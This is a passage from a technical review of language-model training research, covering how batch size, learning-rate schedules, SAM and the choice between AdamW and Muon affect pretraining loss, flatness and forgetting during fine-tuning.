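Vyas and colleagues restrict the hypothesis to "natural settings" and give several exceptions. It fails when the data repeat, because different batch sizes then lead to different minima. It fails in some constructed problems, including one that Wu, Ma and E published in 2018, where noise helps training escape from a sharp minimum. It also fails if weights are compared directly, since two networks can compute the same function with their units in a different order. Vyas and colleagues think a more careful version for weights may be true, but they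 did not test one.

### Counting text instead of updates

Small batches can do very well when measured by loss per token, which is the measure that matters when the amount of text or computation is fixed. Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025), in *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, trained language models for one epoch with batches as small as a single sequence, and found that small batches did as well as large ones or better. This is consistent with the results per update, because batches of one give 512 times as many updates as batches of 512 from the same text.

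Their most thorough test used a model with 30 million active weights and 600 million tokens. For each of seven batch sizes from 1 to 4,096, they tuned SGD, Adam, Adafactor and Muon separately. All four did best at the smallest batch size, where their losses were similar. The differences in loss between the optimisers grew with batch size.

Adam works with tiny batches only if its running average of squared gradients covers a reasonable amount of text. With a fixed $\beta_2$, cutting the batch size also cuts the number of tokens that this average covers. Marek and colleagues therefore change $\beta_2$ whenever the batch size goes from $B$ to $B^*$:

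$$\beta_2^* = \beta_2^{\,B^*/B}$$

A $\beta_2$ of 0.95 with batches of 512 becomes about 0.9999 with batches of one. In a rerun of an earlier experiment where small batches had done badly, rescaling $\beta_2$ this way was enough to close the gap.

In a model with 1.3 billion weights, plain SGD with batches of one matched AdamW with batches of 512, and Adam with batches of one beat it. However, the AdamW run used settings from the GPT-3 paper and was not tuned. In a model with 124 million weights, where the learning rates were tuned, Adam with batches of one only matched AdamW with batches of 512, and SGD was slightly worse.

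Marek and colleagues' explanation is that, with a fixed amount of text, large batches allow fewer updates, so each step has to be longer. The gradient is less reliable over a longer step, which makes the choice of optimiser and settings matter more. This explanation does not involve a better kind of solution.

This mostly agrees with Vyas and colleagues but casts some doubt on the size of the effect they found. Their GPT-2 models used the same learning rate at every batch size, and better settings might have reduced the per-update disadvantage of small batches. This objection applies less to the switching experiments, because both runs have the same settings after the switch.

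### The same switch in larger models

In *Fast Catch-Up, Late Switching*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the switch to larger batches at a much larger scale. Their biggest model had 1.1 billion weights and used about a quarter of them for each token. They trained it on a trillion tokens with AdamW. After each switch, the loss quickly joined the curve of a run that had used the larger batches throughout, even when a run went through four batch sizes in turn. Unlike in the GPT-2 experiment, the curves met at the same number of updates, without a shift.

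They explain the effect with a formula for single-pass SGD in linear regression. Let $t$ be the number of updates times the learning rate $\varepsilon$, $b(\tau)$ the batch size at time $\tau$, and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise in the targets. Ignoring constant factors, the loss above its minimum is

$$t^{-s} + \varepsilon\sigma^2\int_0^t\frac{(t-\tau+1)^{-(1+p)}}{b(\tau)}\,d\tau$$

The term $t^{-s}$ is the part of the task that the model has not yet learned, and it depends on training time but not on batch size. The exponent $s$ is smaller for harder tasks. The integral adds up the noise from past updates, with older noise counting for less. The exponent $p$ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on how the curvature is distributed across directions.

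When the switch happens at time $t$, two runs with different batch sizes therefore differ only in their accumulated noise. After a further time $\delta$, the gap has shrunk in proportion to $\delta^{-p}$. The time the switched run needs to nearly catch up grows like $t^{s/p}$. For $s = 0.4$ and $p = 0.5$, a run switched at time 100,000 takes about 10,000 to catch up. The catch-up time grows more slowly than $t$ only for hard tasks, where $s < p$.

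This explanation does not require a useful bias, because linear regression has no separate bad minima for noise to escape from. It suggests using small batches for most of a run, to get more updates out of the text, and large ones near the end, to remove the noise. In a 200-million-weight model, switching worked best after about 70% of the tokens. When Wang and colleagues compared switch times at equal amounts of text, late switches also worked better than early ones in the larger models.

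The theory assumes SGD with a constant learning rate. Wang and colleagues also tried AdamW with a falling learning rate, and the catch-up still happened, though more slowly towards the end. The largest experiment provides little evidence about very noisy training, because even its small batches contained 1,024 sequences of up to 8,192 tokens, or up to 64 times the text in the small GPT-2 batches.

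In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) continued training checkpoints of the OLMo language models, with 1 and 7 billion weights, for 2 billion tokens at each of several batch sizes. They wanted to find the largest batch size that did not noticeably raise the loss for the same amount of text. This size was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly, and levelled off at around 4,096 documents. They then trained a 1-billion-weight model, increasing the batch size accordingly, and it reached a slightly lower loss than the original run with 43% fewer updates. Removing much of the noise for most of training therefore did not visibly harm the loss, although they also raised the learning rate each time they increased the batch size. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, also report that changing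 the batch size during training produced better final models.

### Weight decay still helps

Vyas and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-5m, showing it each image only once, and found that a small amount of weight decay lowered the test loss. An explicit penalty can therefore help in single-pass training, even though there is no overfitting to prevent, and in principle an implicit one could too.

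They don't explain why weight decay helped. It may have made optimisation easier. ResNet-18 has normalisation layers, and as described earlier, each SGD step in such a network becomes relatively smaller as the weights grow. Weight decay limits this growth. If this is why it helped, the benefit comes from faster learning, but someone who considered only overfitting would still overlook it.

### Biases that these measurements would miss

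The experiments make it unlikely that minibatch noise in single-pass training gives a useful advantage in loss on the training distribution, but they don't rule out other kinds of implicit bias. Vyas and colleagues varied the batch size within each set-up but kept the optimiser the same, so they did not test whether Adam and SGD, or high and low learning rates, lead to different functions. Marek and colleagues did vary the optimiser, but they compared the losses and not the predictions.

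Two models with a total variation distance of zero make identical predictions but may not learn equally well from later data, because they can differ in sharpness, as in the two-factor model. Batch size can affect sharpness in single-pass training too, as it did in Cattaneo and Shigida's pretraining run. None of these pretraining experiments included further training on a different dataset, where a difference in learning would appear.

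## Language models with equal pretraining loss that learn and forget differently

Other researchers have pretrained language models in different ways and then trained them on new material. Models with nearly the same pretraining loss often differ in how well they learn the new material and how much they forget. It is less clear how much of this difference comes from the optimiser.

### Early evidence from artificial text

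Liu, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, argued that pretraining loss alone does not determine how useful a language model is for later tasks. They trained models to fill in hidden words rather than predict the next one. They generated most of the text from a formal grammar or another known source, so they could calculate the lowest possible loss and train models until they almost reached it. To test each model on a new task, such as identifying a symbol in the grammar's structure, they usually trained only a linear classifier on the model's internal activations.

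Among models with nearly equal pretraining loss, accuracy on the new task varied with training length, model size and training procedure. When training continued after the loss had stopped falling, accuracy rose by a further 1.6 percentage points on text from the grammar and 4.0 points on text from a simple statistical model of sequences. Larger models scored up to 6.9 points higher than smaller ones. A model with 235 million weights scored 49.2% on one task after ordinary training with AdamW, but 42.3% when Liu and colleagues added an objective designed to spoil its performance on later tasks. The two pretraining losses were 3.204 and 3.206.

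Continued training is the cleanest of these comparisons, because only the number of steps changes. The spoiling objective shows that models with equal loss can be very different, but nobody would train with it in practice. Larger models may also do better simply because they give the classifier more signals to use.

Liu and colleagues also trained models on real text, where the models did not reach the lowest possible loss. On a collection of novels, a 330-million-weight model reached the same loss with or without dropout and weight decay. After fine-tuning, the version trained without them scored 1.3 to 2.7 points worse on three language tasks. This difference comes from explicit penalties, not from the optimiser's implicit bias.

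### Flatness in the early experiments

In all three situations, the models that did better on later tasks had a smaller Hessian trace, which is the sum of the loss's curvatures along each weight. The trace was 8.0 for the ordinary AdamW model and 19.3 for the spoiled one. As model size rose from 9 million to 950 million weights, the trace fell from 19.8 to 12.6 and accuracy on one task rose from 40.4% to 50.5%.

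Liu and colleagues also proved that SGD can produce this flatness. Label noise, as described earlier, makes SGD drift towards solutions with a small trace. Language modelling needs no artificial noise, because even a perfect model can't be certain which word is missing, so individual examples still produce gradients at the lowest possible loss. At that point the covariance of these gradients equals the Hessian. With learning rate $\eta$ and batches of size $B$, SGD then drifts along the set of perfect solutions according to

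$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\frac{1}{4B}\,\nabla\,\mathrm{tr}\,H(\theta)$$

where one unit of $t$ is $1/\eta^2$ steps and the gradient covers only directions that keep the loss at its minimum. The theorem assumes that training starts from an exact minimum. It fits the two artificial-text runs in which Liu and colleagues watched the trace fall after the loss had converged, since both used SGD. It doesn't cover AdamW, which they used for most of the other models.

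A second proof links flatness to performance on a later task, using a toy language of brackets. Every sentence has equal numbers of left and right brackets, and the model must fill in one that is hidden. In "( _", the hidden bracket must be a right bracket. A one-layer Transformer can solve this by using two ReLUs to compute the difference between the numbers of left and right brackets. It can also memorise the answers with many random units whose outputs partly cancel. Both solutions have zero loss, but only the first helps with the later task, which is to report this difference for any string of brackets. Liu and colleagues proved that the flattest solution has no cancelling units, and that after refitting its output layer on $n$ examples, it solves the later task exactly with probability at least $1 - 2^{-n}$.

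The first proof does not cover the bracket model, which uses squared error. When that error is zero, every example's gradient is also zero, so the drift in the first proof stops. The bracket proof shows that the flattest solution transfers well in one artificial language, but not that SGD would find it.

### Longer pretraining can make fine-tuning worse

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found that longer pretraining can make a language model worse after fine-tuning, which they call catastrophic overtraining. They fine-tuned public checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion weights, on examples of helpful answers. The checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was better before fine-tuning than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. After fine-tuning, it was up to 3% worse at following instructions and about 2% worse on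 a set of science questions.

Models with 7 billion weights showed no such decline when trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is roughly 430 tokens per weight, compared with 3,000 for the smaller model, so larger models may need much more text before the decline appears.

The public checkpoints came from a single run with a falling learning rate, so the later ones had both more training and lower learning rates. To remove the difference in learning rate, Springer and colleagues pretrained models with 15 to 90 million weights on 4 to 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero at the end of every run. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The more text a model had trained on, the more the noise raised its loss. At first the lower starting loss outweighed this extra sensitivity, but with enough pretraining the loss after adding noise began to rise.

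Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate followed the same pattern. Choosing the best learning rate for each model helped but did not always prevent the decline. In the 30-million-weight model, the loss on pretraining text eventually rose for four of six fine-tuning datasets, and the loss on the new task rose for two. A lower learning rate could protect the old abilities, but the model then learned the new task somewhat less well.

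Springer and colleagues explain the effect with a two-layer linear network that learns the singular values of its target one at a time, largest first. Learning a singular value $\sigma$ lowers the loss by $\sigma^2$. Each layer then carries a factor of about $\sqrt\sigma$, which multiplies any noise in the other layer. If the layers are $d \times d$ matrices and the noise has variance $\gamma^2$, this costs $2d\gamma^2\sigma$. The total change in the noisy loss is therefore

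$$(2d\gamma^2 - \sigma)\,\sigma$$

With $d = 100$ and $\gamma = 0.05$, learning a singular value of 1 lowers the noisy loss by 0.5, but learning a singular value of 0.25 raises it by 0.0625. Without noise, learning the smaller value would lower the loss by 0.0625.

Fine-tuning on a related task moves each learned singular value from $\sigma$ to a new value $\sigma'$ and adds $(\sigma' - \sigma)^2$ to the loss on the old task. Values that pretraining has not yet learned stay at zero during fine-tuning. If $\sigma'$ is more than twice $\sigma$, the increase exceeds the $\sigma^2$ by which learning that value had reduced the loss, so the model would have ended with a lower loss on the old task if it had never learned the value.

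The damage from overtraining seems to contradict Liu and colleagues, who found that longer training helped. Springer and colleagues reply that those gains came after convergence, which pretraining on web text rarely reaches. The two studies also tested different things. Liu and colleagues mostly measured how well a model's internal representations suited a new task, while overtraining mainly damages what the model already knew.

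Overtraining shows that a better base model can become a worse fine-tuned model, which is a reason to look for training choices that make models less sensitive to fine-tuning. Overtraining alone is not evidence of implicit bias, because the checkpoints have different pretraining losses.

### Learning rates in both phases

In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) first fine-tuned four open models of about a billion weights each at several constant learning rates. At the same training loss on the new data, models fine-tuned at higher learning rates had lost more accuracy on general benchmarks, and their internal representations had rotated further from those of the base model. This is an implicit bias of fine-tuning rather than pretraining, since each model's runs started from the same weights and fit the new training data equally well.

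They explain this by how the loss changes along a single step. Doubling the length of a step roughly doubles the change in the representations but lowers the loss by less than twice as much. For example, if a step of length 0.5 lowers the loss by 0.75 and a step of length 1 lowers it by 1, the longer step lowers the loss by a third less per unit of change. Training with long steps must therefore move the representations further to reach the same loss.

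Starting from a sharper base model had the same effect as raising the learning rate. Rofin and colleagues therefore looked for what makes base models sharp. They suspected the gradual lowering of the learning rate during pretraining, since a lower learning rate allows a sharper solution at the edge of stability. Calculating exact sharpness takes too much computation for large models, so they estimated it from how much a model's predictions changed under small random noise. They had first checked on a 14-million-weight model that this estimate followed the real value.

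The estimate rose during pretraining in five open models. Two of these, Apertus 8B and SmolLM3-3B, were trained for most of the run at a constant learning rate, which was lowered at the end. In both, the estimate stayed flat until the learning rate began to fall, then rose steeply. When Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned SmolLM3 checkpoints for 500 steps each, forgetting increased suddenly at the same point in pretraining.

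A direct test did not confirm the explanation. Rofin and colleagues resumed SmolLM3's pretraining from a late checkpoint for 2,000 steps, or about 4 billion tokens. One run kept the learning rate constant and the other lowered it to zero over the second half. The estimated sharpness followed similar curves in both runs, perhaps declining slightly, although they had expected it to rise only in the run that lowered the learning rate. They suspect that the runs were too short or that switching to a different dataset disturbed them, and acknowledge that they can't claim a causal link.

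Their account also has to explain why longer pretraining still made models more sensitive in the controlled runs of Springer and colleagues, where every model finished with a learning rate of zero. Longer runs spend more steps at low learning rates, which might be enough to explain this. Learning-rate decay seems likely to contribute to overtraining, but so far the evidence from large models is only that the two coincide in time.

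### Pretraining for flatter solutions

Watts and colleagues varied the pretraining recipe in more than 80 runs, with models of 20, 60 and 150 million weights trained on 4 to 192 billion tokens. Some recipes changed only ordinary AdamW settings. Others used sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which takes a small step up the gradient, computes a new gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. SAM therefore tends to find weights where the loss stays low after a small disturbance, but each step takes about twice as much compute.

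Models with 60 million weights were pretrained on 192 billion tokens with either AdamW or SAM, then fine-tuned on computer code. At the same loss on the code, the loss on pretraining text had risen by about 0.5 for the AdamW models and 0.1 for the SAM models. The benefit of SAM grew with the amount of pretraining. It was smallest when the models were fine-tuned on general instructions, probably because those were most similar to the pretraining text.

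Watts and colleagues found that SAM models forgot less than AdamW models with equal pretraining loss. They made this comparison because SAM models had similar or slightly worse losses before fine-tuning, so they might have forgotten less only because they were less trained. For three of the five datasets, AdamW models became more fragile once their pretraining loss fell to about 3.43, while SAM models kept improving.

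A higher peak learning rate also gave a better combination of old and new losses after fine-tuning, even when it made the base model worse. So did a shorter period of learning-rate decay. The best base model came from decaying the learning rate over the last 20% of training, but the best fine-tuned model came from decaying it over only the last 5%, the shortest period tried. These results support the part of Rofin and colleagues' account that their own test failed to confirm, though in much smaller models. The comparisons used equal amounts of text, not equal pretraining loss. But the models trained with high learning rates had a lower absolute loss on the old text after fine-tuning, so their advantage was not merely that they had less to forget.

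To test the idea at a larger scale, Watts and colleagues took an OLMo-2-1B checkpoint trained on 4 trillion tokens and trained it on another 50 billion with either the standard recipe or SAM. The two models' average benchmark scores were almost equal, at 43.2 and 42.9. After fine-tuning on two mathematics datasets, the SAM model's score fell 31% and 22% less than the standard model's, and after fine-tuning on general instructions it fell 35% less. SAM showed no benefit when the models were fine-tuned on text about music. Storing the weights with four bits each, which changes them without any later data, lowered the SAM model's score 40% less than the standard model's.

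The size of the benefit therefore depends on the later data, as expected if only the curvature along the direction of fine-tuning matters.

Watts and colleagues also measured curvature along the actual fine-tuning direction in the 60-million-weight models. SAM and high learning rates both reduced it. The quadratic forgetting formula usually predicted more forgetting than occurred, and its predictions got worse with more pretraining and with larger fine-tuning steps. Curvature seems to explain whether forgetting rises or falls better than it explains by how much.

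### Rewarding gradient alignment

*Nexus* tests gradient alignment rather than flatness. Pretraining data come from many sources, such as code, mathematics and encyclopaedias, and each source has its own loss. *Nexus* argues that a model should do better on new tasks if it ends near the minimum of every source's loss than if it ends at a compromise between minima that are far apart.

For quadratic losses, the argument gives an exact result. Let $a$ be the curvature, $K$ the number of sources and $\sigma^2$ the average squared distance of their minima from the centre of the distribution they come from. The average of the $K$ minima is slightly closer to those $K$ than to a new one, so at equal training loss the expected loss on a new source is higher by

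$$\frac{a\sigma^2}{K}$$

The formula favours solutions whose minima are close together, but the advantage shrinks as the number of sources grows. With 50 sources, the gap is only 4% of the loss that comes from the spread of the minima, $a\sigma^2/2$. The theorem also assumes that new tasks come from the same distribution as the training sources, so it can't by itself account for a large gain on a benchmark.

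The method works like Sequential Reptile, so its updates also favour aligned gradients. Every inner step has a fixed length, so the updates favour high cosine similarity between gradients instead of a large inner product. AdamW then uses the total movement over these steps as its gradient. The method takes almost the same amount of compute as ordinary training because it needs no extra gradients.

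With models of 130 million to 3 billion weights, the average gain over eight benchmarks grew with size, from 0.8 to 3.2 percentage points. The 3-billion-weight results were as follows, with benchmark scores in per cent:

| Training | Optimiser | Pretraining loss | School maths | Competition maths | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main run | AdamW | 1.606 | 44 | 32 | 37.1 |
| Main run | Nexus | 1.602 | 59 | 40 | 40.3 |
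| Twice the tokens | AdamW | 1.591 | 54 | 33 | 38.0 |
| Twice the tokens | Nexus | 1.588 | 62 | 33 | 41.7 |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | AdamW | 1.526 | 60 | 32 | 41.0 |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Nexus | 1.528 | 59 | 41 | 43.4 |

The average gain is fairly consistent, but the gain of 15 points on school mathematics falls to 8 points with more tokens and disappears with the cosine schedule. With that schedule, AdamW alone scores higher than Nexus does in the main run. The individual benchmark scores look noisy, so the average is a better guide to the size of the effect.

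It is also uncertain whether gradient alignment causes the gain. In the main run, performance improved most on the school mathematics problems, yet the similarity between their gradients and the pretraining gradients fell slightly, from 0.037 to 0.033. The distance from the trained weights to the nearest solution for these problems shrank by less than 3%.

A more ordinary explanation is that the method changes how much the model learns from each source. Two models can have nearly equal average loss even if one has a lower loss on some sources and a higher loss on others. When the share of mathematics in the training data rose from 10% to 70%, the method's gains on mathematics shrank, while its gains on general knowledge grew from 1.1 to 5.8 points. *Nexus* describes the method as acting like an automatic adjustment of the data mixture, so mixing the data differently might achieve part of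 the same gain.

### What ordinary optimisers supply

Experiments with SAM and Nexus show that deliberately changing the optimiser can improve a model at nearly equal pretraining loss, but not that ordinary optimisers already produce the useful property. If they produced enough of it, adding more would make little difference, as Geiping and colleagues found when they added SGD's penalty to ordinary SGD in image experiments.

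The evidence suggests that ordinary optimisers produce too little alignment. *Nexus* reports that AdamW often ends where the minima of different sources are far apart, and that doubling the training length did not close the gap. Muon improved benchmark scores by about as much as its lower pretraining loss would predict, so it showed no extra bias towards solutions that transfer well. Combining Nexus with Muon did not help, and the paper has not identified why. All these tests kept the weights fixed after pretraining, so they do not show whether AdamW and Muon models would respond differently to later training.

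Ordinary training settings clearly affect flatness. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment that comes closest to isolating this effect. The researchers pretrained models of 6 million weights at different learning rates, stopping each at the same loss on English text, then fine-tuned them to the same loss on Spanish text. Models pretrained at higher learning rates forgot less English. All the models had the same architecture and data source, and none was trained with an explicit sharpness term.

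These models' learning rates did not fall before training stopped, which weakens the comparison. The swings described earlier add to the measured loss at a high learning rate, so the model with the higher rate could be better trained than the other despite their equal loss. Fine-tuning at a smaller learning rate might remove the swings, which would hide some forgetting. The SAM comparison at equal loss avoids this problem because its models' learning rates did fall, but SAM is not an ordinary optimiser.

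Ordinary training can also produce the wrong bias. When Watts and colleagues pretrained models with the standard AdamW recipe, curvature along the fine-tuning direction kept rising as they used more text. Developers choose a moderate peak learning rate and a long decay to get the lowest pretraining loss, but these settings made the models more fragile than other settings of the same optimiser did.

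### Limited capacity and replay

A model may also forget because it has reached its storage capacity. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a language model stores about 2 to 4 bits per weight, so a model with 6 million weights would hold 1.5 to 3 megabytes. After they trained a model of this size on 100 billion tokens, it could not reach a low loss on English and Spanish at the same time. Any improvement in one language necessarily made the model worse at the other, whatever path the optimiser took.

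Explanations based on capacity and sharpness make many of the same predictions. A small model uses up its capacity as pretraining continues, so it should become harder to fine-tune, while a larger model should be able to train on more text before this happens. This matches the difference that Springer and colleagues found between models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights. Marek and colleagues also found that larger models forgot less than smaller ones with the same pretraining loss. Liu and colleagues had attributed a similar advantage of size to flatness, and varying size alone cannot distinguish the two explanations in either study.

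Models of the same size and loss can forget different amounts. SAM and AdamW models matched in this way did, and so did models fine-tuned from one checkpoint at different learning rates. Limited capacity therefore does not fully explain forgetting. It probably sets a minimum amount, and the optimiser affects how far above that minimum the model ends up.

The fine-tuning objective may matter more than either. Ordinary fine-tuning has no term for the old data, so nothing in the loss discourages forgetting. Marek and colleagues added such a term. They showed the model some pretraining text during fine-tuning, which is called replay, and penalised changes in its predictions on that text. They pretrained a model with 205 million weights on 30 billion tokens and fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematical text. Replay removed most of the forgetting, and the model still learned the mathematics.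 Replaying text that the model had generated worked as well as replaying real pretraining text.

Replay also worked when Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with a billion weights, was taught a language for describing computer chips. This model and the earlier one could both learn the new material and keep the old, so they had enough capacity. In small models close to their capacity, strong replay reduced forgetting of the old text but kept them from reaching the target loss on the new text.

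In a comparison across model sizes and amounts of pretraining, adding replay reduced forgetting much more than using a larger model. Replay also allowed fine-tuning at high learning rates, which would otherwise have caused severe forgetting. Developers who can use replay therefore need a flat base model less. But a higher pretraining learning rate reduced forgetting even with replay, at least in the models with 6 million weights.

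## Changing the optimiser between pretraining and fine-tuning

If AdamW and Muon reach different solutions in pretraining, the best optimiser for fine-tuning may depend on which of them pretrained the model. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* tests this by pretraining the same network once with each optimiser and then fine-tuning both models with each. If AdamW is simply a gentler way to fine-tune, it should do better on both models. If the better optimiser depends on which was used in pretraining, the pretrained solutions respond differently to later data.

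### Four combinations of optimisers

The network had the size of GPT-2-small, about 123 million weights, and trained on 8 billion tokens of web text. Before any fine-tuning, the two models had these losses on held-out text:

| Kind of text | Pretrained with AdamW | Pretrained with Muon |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 3.010 | 2.974 |
| Instructions | 3.483 | 3.235 |
| Mathematics | 3.510 | 3.200 |
| Code | 3.264 | 3.000 |

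Muon was ahead by 0.036 on the kind of text the models had already been trained on, and by 0.25 to 0.31 on the three kinds they would be trained on next. Both optimisers used a learning rate of 0.003, which may have suited one better than the other.

The paper then fine-tunes each model on each new dataset for about two epochs, at four or five learning rates. A higher learning rate usually causes more learning and more forgetting, so a comparison at a single rate can favour either optimiser. The paper therefore plots the loss on the new data against the loss on web text for many checkpoints, and keeps those that no other checkpoint from the same method beats on both losses.

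On all three datasets, the AdamW and Muon models each achieved the best trade-off between learning the new data and forgetting when fine-tuned with the optimiser used in pretraining. Models fine-tuned with SGD learned the new data reasonably well but forgot far more.

The paper repeated the fine-tuning on mathematics with Llama-2-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, pretrained with AdamW. AdamW again gave the best trade-off. No suitable open model of that size had been pretrained with Muon, so this result supports the claim only for models pretrained with AdamW.

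### Repetitions in other models

*Muon Is Scalable for LLM Training*, the 2025 report on the Moonlight models, found that models pretrained with Muon did better when fine-tuned with Muon. Later papers disagree slightly about its other result, which concerns using Muon to fine-tune models pretrained with Adam. Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026), in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, describe Muon as worse than Adam in this setting, while Geetika, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms*, call it competitive in many cases.

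Qu and colleagues pretrained two models of 561 million weights on about 11 billion tokens, and tuned the Adam run so that both had similar benchmark scores. This removes much of the difference in quality that complicates the GPT-2 comparison. They then fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, choosing the best learning rate for each method. Some runs used LoRA, which freezes the pretrained matrices and trains a small low-rank addition to each. The table gives perplexity (the exponential of the loss) as a fraction of its value before fine-tuning, so lower is better:

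| Fine-tuning method | Pretrained with Muon | Pretrained with Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Muon, all weights | 0.716 | 0.719 |
| Adam, all weights | 0.739 | 0.710 |
| Muon, LoRA | 0.719 | 0.723 |
| Adam, LoRA | 0.733 | 0.721 |

The better optimiser again depended on which one was used in pretraining, but the effect was small. Using the worse one for all the weights raised the loss by about 0.03 on the Muon model and 0.01 on the Adam model.

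Qu and colleagues measured forgetting in Llama-2-7B. After training on mathematics, the model solved 61.7% of school problems with Adam and 57.4% with Muon. Its average score on five commonsense benchmarks fell from 63.5% to 56.8% with Adam and 55.4% with Muon, so Muon learned less and forgot more. A version of Muon that makes the singular values of its updates more nearly equal forgot even more, scoring 54.1%. The gap in learning was smaller when the new data were code and vanished when they were general instructions.

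Geetika and colleagues compared optimisers at equal loss on the new data, using models with 124 million and 70 million weights. Averaged over code, mathematics, music and chat, fine-tuning with Muon-type methods caused about 1.6 times as much forgetting as AdamW in the larger model and 2.1 times as much in the smaller one. Nearly all of the gap in the larger model came from code and mathematics. After training on music, the loss on old text rose by 0.115 with Muon and 0.106 with AdamW.

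It is unclear whether a change of optimiser caused this extra forgetting. Geetika and colleagues write that every run started from the same model, pretrained with AdamW, but their tables list a different starting loss for each optimiser, which suggests that each was also used for the last stage of pretraining. If so, the Muon runs did not change optimiser just before fine-tuning.

*Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026) reports by far the largest comparison, with nearly 600 pretraining runs and 29,000 fine-tuning runs on models of 30 to 600 million weights. AdamW was consistently better for fine-tuning models pretrained with AdamW, but neither optimiser was consistently better for models pretrained with Muon. The advice to keep using AdamW on an AdamW model therefore has good support, but the advice to keep using Muon on a Muon model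 is less certain.

### Differences in weights and activations

Pretraining with Muon leaves weight matrices whose singular values are more even. A common measure of this is stable rank, which divides the sum of the squared singular values by the square of the largest:

$$\frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

A matrix with singular values 3 and 1 has a stable rank of about 1.1, and one with two equal singular values has a stable rank of 2. The average stable rank across the layers of the GPT-2 models was 65.75 with AdamW and 114.72 with Muon. Qu and colleagues also found a higher stable rank with Muon in their larger models, at least in the attention layers. One would expect this because the final weights are largely the sum of Muon's evened-out updates.

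The two optimisers also affect activations, the signals that pass between layers. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* measures how evenly a layer's $d$ input signals share the activity:

$$\frac{\|x\|_1}{\sqrt{d}\,\|x\|_2}$$

This is 1 if all the signals have the same size and $1/\sqrt{d}$ if only one is active. It was lower with AdamW, so the activity was concentrated in fewer signals.

The paper's explanation is that each optimiser limits its updates in a particular norm, as in the theorems on margins. Sign descent, the stand-in for Adam, limits the largest entry of the update, and Muon limits the largest singular value. For a weight matrix $W$ with input $x$, these norms give two bounds on the output:

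$$\|Wx\|_\infty \le \max_{i,j}|W_{ij}|\;\|x\|_1, \qquad \|Wx\|_2 \le \sigma_1(W)\,\|x\|_2$$

The bound for Adam contains the one-norm $\|x\|_1$. Penalising a one-norm is a standard way to get sparse solutions, so the paper suggests that Adam implicitly has a similar effect on the inputs.

The paper tests this idea with two more optimisers. One changes only the entry with the largest gradient in each row of a matrix, and the other does the same for each column. The row version produced sparser inputs and outputs, as the paper predicted. But the printed derivation seems to swap the norms of the two optimisers. The largest absolute row sum of a matrix limits the largest output entry relative to the largest input entry, but the paper treats it as the limit on the output's one-norm relative to the input's. If the code follows the printed formulas, these two results contradict the theory. They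 would still show that the update rule affects how sparse the activations are, because the architecture and data stayed the same.

### Why matching updates might forget less

If fine-tuning changes a layer's matrix by $\Delta W$, the layer's output on an old input $x$ changes by $\Delta W x$. Suppose two inputs have length 1, but one has a single active signal and the other has 100 equally active signals. Their one-norms are 1 and 10, so if no entry of $\Delta W$ is larger than 0.01 in magnitude, no output can change by more than 0.01 for the first input or 0.1 for the second. AdamW keeps the entries of its updates small, so it should do less damage to a model with sparse inputs, which is the kind of model that AdamW pretraining produces.

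The paper turns this intuition into a theorem by approximating the forgetting in each layer as

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\,\|\Delta W x\|_2^2$$

where the average is over old inputs. It starts from the curvature formula for forgetting and assumes that the curvature of a layer depends only on its inputs. It also treats the loss on the new data as a straight slope with a fixed gradient $G$.

Under these approximations, sparsity itself does not affect how much forgetting a given $\Delta W$ causes, because the expression depends on the inputs only through the average of $xx^\top$. For example, a dataset split evenly between (1, 0) and (0, 1) has the same average as one split evenly between (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Only the first dataset is sparse, but any $\Delta W$ causes the same forgetting on both.

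It is also possible to solve for the update that forgets least for a given improvement on the new data. It is proportional to

$$-\,G\,\big(\mathbb{E}[xx^\top]\big)^{-1}$$

This is plain gradient descent if the input signals are uncorrelated and equally strong, but it is generally neither AdamW's update nor Muon's. In the experiments, however, SGD forgot far more than the other optimisers.

To prove its theorem, the paper adds two stronger assumptions. The first is that the fine-tuning updates line up with the old inputs so well that the bounds above are nearly equalities. The second is that in a model pretrained with AdamW, a few signals carry most of the activity, however wide the layer is. The measurements show only that AdamW's activations are sparser than Muon's, which is a much weaker claim, and the paper acknowledges that the second assumption may be too strong.

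Even with these assumptions, the theorem doesn't cover fine-tuning a Muon model with AdamW, because the class of optimisers it compares with Muon in that case excludes AdamW. It also describes a single step, while the GPT-2 runs took 800 to 6,100 steps. The evidence from the experiments that the effect exists is therefore much stronger than the theoretical support for what causes it.

### How far the weights move

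A simpler explanation is that fine-tuning with a different optimiser from the one used in pretraining moves the weights too far. Qu and colleagues measured how much the direction of the weights changed in Llama-2-7B. When they fine-tuned all the weights on mathematics or code, the direction changed 5.6 to 7.4 times as much with Muon as with Adam. With general instructions, where Muon did as well as Adam, the direction changed less with Muon.

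The models were also more sensitive to the learning rate after a change of optimiser. In the models with 561 million weights, the best learning rate was lower when the two optimisers differed. LoRA, which restricts how the weights can change, largely removed the gap on mathematics in Llama-2-7B, which then scored about 59.6% with either optimiser. As Qu and colleagues loosened the restriction by raising the rank of the LoRA matrices, the results with Muon eventually got worse while those with Adam kept improving.

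Distance probably explains only part of the effect. The comparison of distances used the best learning rate for the new task, but the GPT-2 comparison covered a range of learning rates, and the matched optimiser still gave the better trade-off.

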